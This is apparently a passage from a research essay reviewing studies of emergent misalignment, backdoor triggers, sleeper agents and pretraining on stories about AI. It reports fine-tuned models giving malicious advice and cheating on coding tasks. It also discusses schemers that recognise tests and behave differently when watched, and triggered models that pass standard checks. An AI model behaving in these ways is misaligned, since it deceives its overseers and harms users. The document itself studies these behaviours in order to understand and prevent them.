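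Shah and colleagues also describe an agent whose behaviour fell between the intended goal and a simpler one. It had to collect apples, and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. Its training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, it kept collecting more shields than it should have, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples.

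One experiment with a large language model is harder to explain by a bias towards simplicity. Researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The rule that fits this behaviour is "ask for each unknown value, and always ask at least one question", which is longer than the intended rule. Gopher picked up the pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters, so this is only indirect evidence about training, but it does show that a model doesn't always follow the shorter of two rules that fit its examples.

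### One narrow flaw and many bad answers

Language models have a wider range of motives to draw on than game-playing agents, because they have learned from text about all kinds of people. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change which of these people a model's answers resemble. In one experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026; first reported in 2025).

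At least two solutions fit this training data. The model could write insecure code when someone asks for code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become malicious more generally. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions unrelated to code, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model recommended hiring a hitman when a user said they had had enough of their husband. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

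The 20% figure depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues had selected those eight questions for showing interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most answers were acceptable on both sets, so the model had not simply adopted the general solution.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. A helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a class, but would not give it to an unsuspecting user. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

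A simplicity bias could have explained either broad misalignment or misalignment limited to code. "Be malicious" is a shorter description than "be malicious only when writing code", which favours the broad result. But the model already knew how to behave well before fine-tuning, and the narrow solution might be a simpler change to that model, since it leaves everything outside coding alone. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

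### Whether larger models are more susceptible

The same supplement describes the effect as stronger in larger and more capable models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 showed very little of the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The correlation between size and severity of the effect was 0.67. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs.

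Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average change |
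|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between model size and average change is about −0.1. None of these eight models has more than 200 billion parameters, the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent cases, so this result doesn't rule out a rise at that scale. Some of the differences between models may have other causes. For example, the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, and Ministral-3-14B lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

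The result also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they fine-tuned became misaligned on their test, though the larger ones were still worse. Someone who had studied only insecure code in models of up to 32 billion parameters might have concluded that broad misalignment was rare and not worth worrying about.

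This is a serious problem for extrapolating from seven-input networks. Even among language models, which are much more alike, results from small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. Size may also affect whether deliberately planted bad behaviour survives safety training. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that it survived best in their largest models. A bias measured in a tiny network could therefore weaken or reverse in a large one, though none of this shows that large models favour scheming.

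### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this comparison as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given parameter norm, the overall size of the change to the parameters. Stability is how well a solution keeps working when those parameters are perturbed.

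These measures are the closest thing to a test of inductive bias for dispositions, because both are related to volume. Suppose we draw the changes to the parameters from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on the original model. The probability density at a distance d from that model is proportional to

exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the general solution lies at a distance of 10σ and the narrow one at 12σ. The density is then e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times higher at the general solution, so a modest difference in norm can matter a great deal. Stability reflects the width of the region around each solution, and small differences in width also compound, as they did with the poisoned networks.

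Belrose argued that claims that there are "more" schemers should be claims about volume, and this is roughly what such a claim would look like for two real dispositions. But researchers have to produce both solutions before they can compare them, which is feasible for insecure code but much harder for a schemer and its aligned counterpart. The distances also start from a model that has already been through pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text. A solution can be close to that model because of what the model learned from the text, regardless of the solution's volume among randomly drawn parameters.

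Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate in different ways to look for a narrower solution. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but behaved clearly better on unrelated questions, and they didn't find one. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, although changing the learning rate covers only a small part of what training could do.

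In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with insecure code, models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before they became detectably misaligned elsewhere. If models learned the simplest solution first, as the tree-chopping agent seemed to, the broad misbehaviour should have appeared early. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. With medical advice, the misbehaviour appeared after only about 39% of the progress on the task, and stopping early could not avoid it while keeping that much of the performance. Which solution comes first therefore depends on the data, and perhaps on how closely the narrow task resembles the test questions.

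Resemblance to the training data also predicts which prompts will get harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the fine-tuning data and on 822 test prompts before any fine-tuning, then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from averages over groups of prompts and from the layer that worked best, so predictions for single prompts would probably be worse.

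This measurement, taken beforehand, predicts a good deal, but it measures similarity rather than simplicity. In another test, Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data and changed only its format, for instance by turning medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Changing the format hardly affects the length of the shortest description of a malicious character, so program length alone can't explain the drop.

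Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona the model has already learned from text. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in a model with 14 billion parameters. He compared the model's activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and identified a small set of directions that separate the two. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned that behaviour without becoming misaligned.

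Nadaf also checked whether the model could move towards the reckless persona along a *flat* direction, one in which the parameters can change while barely changing the loss. One might expect this if a large volume explained the effect. He found no such direction. The loss curved about seven times as steeply towards the persona as in a matched set of random directions. If this holds for other models, the persona's advantage doesn't come from flatness around the original model. It may come instead from how much a small step towards the persona helps with the new task.

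Li and colleagues dispute the persona account more generally. Training on medical advice and training on financial advice produced internal changes in similar directions, but the changes from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. There may therefore be no single general solution whose simplicity can be compared with that of the narrow one.

### Stories about AI

If learned goals depend on what a model already represents, its pretraining data could affect which motives it acquires. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different collections of text. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was extra documents, such as invented news stories and film plots, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves well in one model's extra documents and badly in the other's.

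The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers or to the AI's own values. They had based the extra documents on some of these questions and kept others aside. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
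|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models have the same size and general design, so a prior over randomly drawn parameters doesn't explain these differences. This is compatible with training data cancelling in Bayes' rule, because changing the data changes which functions fit.

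The effect also persisted after further training in conversation and safety. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on stories about misbehaving AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so training text about AI doesn't carry over to a model's behavior in a straightforward way.

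OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effect didn't generalize far. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies on the same two collections of documents, one with stories about good AI and the other with stories about bad AI. They then trained the copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on stories about good AI generally did no better than the one trained on stories about bad AI. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, both copies' average scores were indistinguishable from those of a model trained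 on neither collection.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion and introduced most of them much earlier. Multiple-choice questions may also mainly measure what a model predicts an AI in a story would do. Still, the OpenAI result is more relevant to predicting how a deployed agent will act, and in that experiment further training had a larger effect than the stories.

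Together, these studies make it unlikely that the prior at random initialisation is the main factor in which motives a language model learns easily. Pretraining text clearly changes what a model tends to say about an AI's choices, and fine-tuning builds on features the model already has. The prior still influences which features the model learns from that text, but several stages of training alter its effects before the model is finished.

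### Dispositions that stay hidden

Every experiment described so far depends on the model's behaviour revealing what it has learned. The CoinRun agent's behaviour did so as soon as the researchers moved the coin, because the agent did not recognise that it was being tested. A schemer that recognised the test would have fetched the coin. Models with emergent misalignment are also very unlike competent schemers, since they volunteer that humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

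A disposition can also stay hidden from testers who don't know what triggers it, even if the model isn't scheming. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehave only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appears in the user's message. According to Domingues and colleagues, other researchers found that some methods for reducing emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave in contexts that act as triggers.

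OpenAI raises a related concern about its own experiment. Training on documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognising tests, and so improve its scores without improving its behaviour. To check this, researchers would have to compare how a model acts when it believes it is being watched with how it acts when it believes it isn't. None of the experiments above made that comparison.

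In the experiments with triggers, a single word was enough to switch a large language model from good behaviour to bad. Belrose and Pope claim that networks are biased against sharp changes in behaviour, but that bias is not strong enough to prevent such a switch when the training data contains examples of it. A schemer would have to learn its switch without any examples of the bad behaviour, and these experiments don't show how likely that is.
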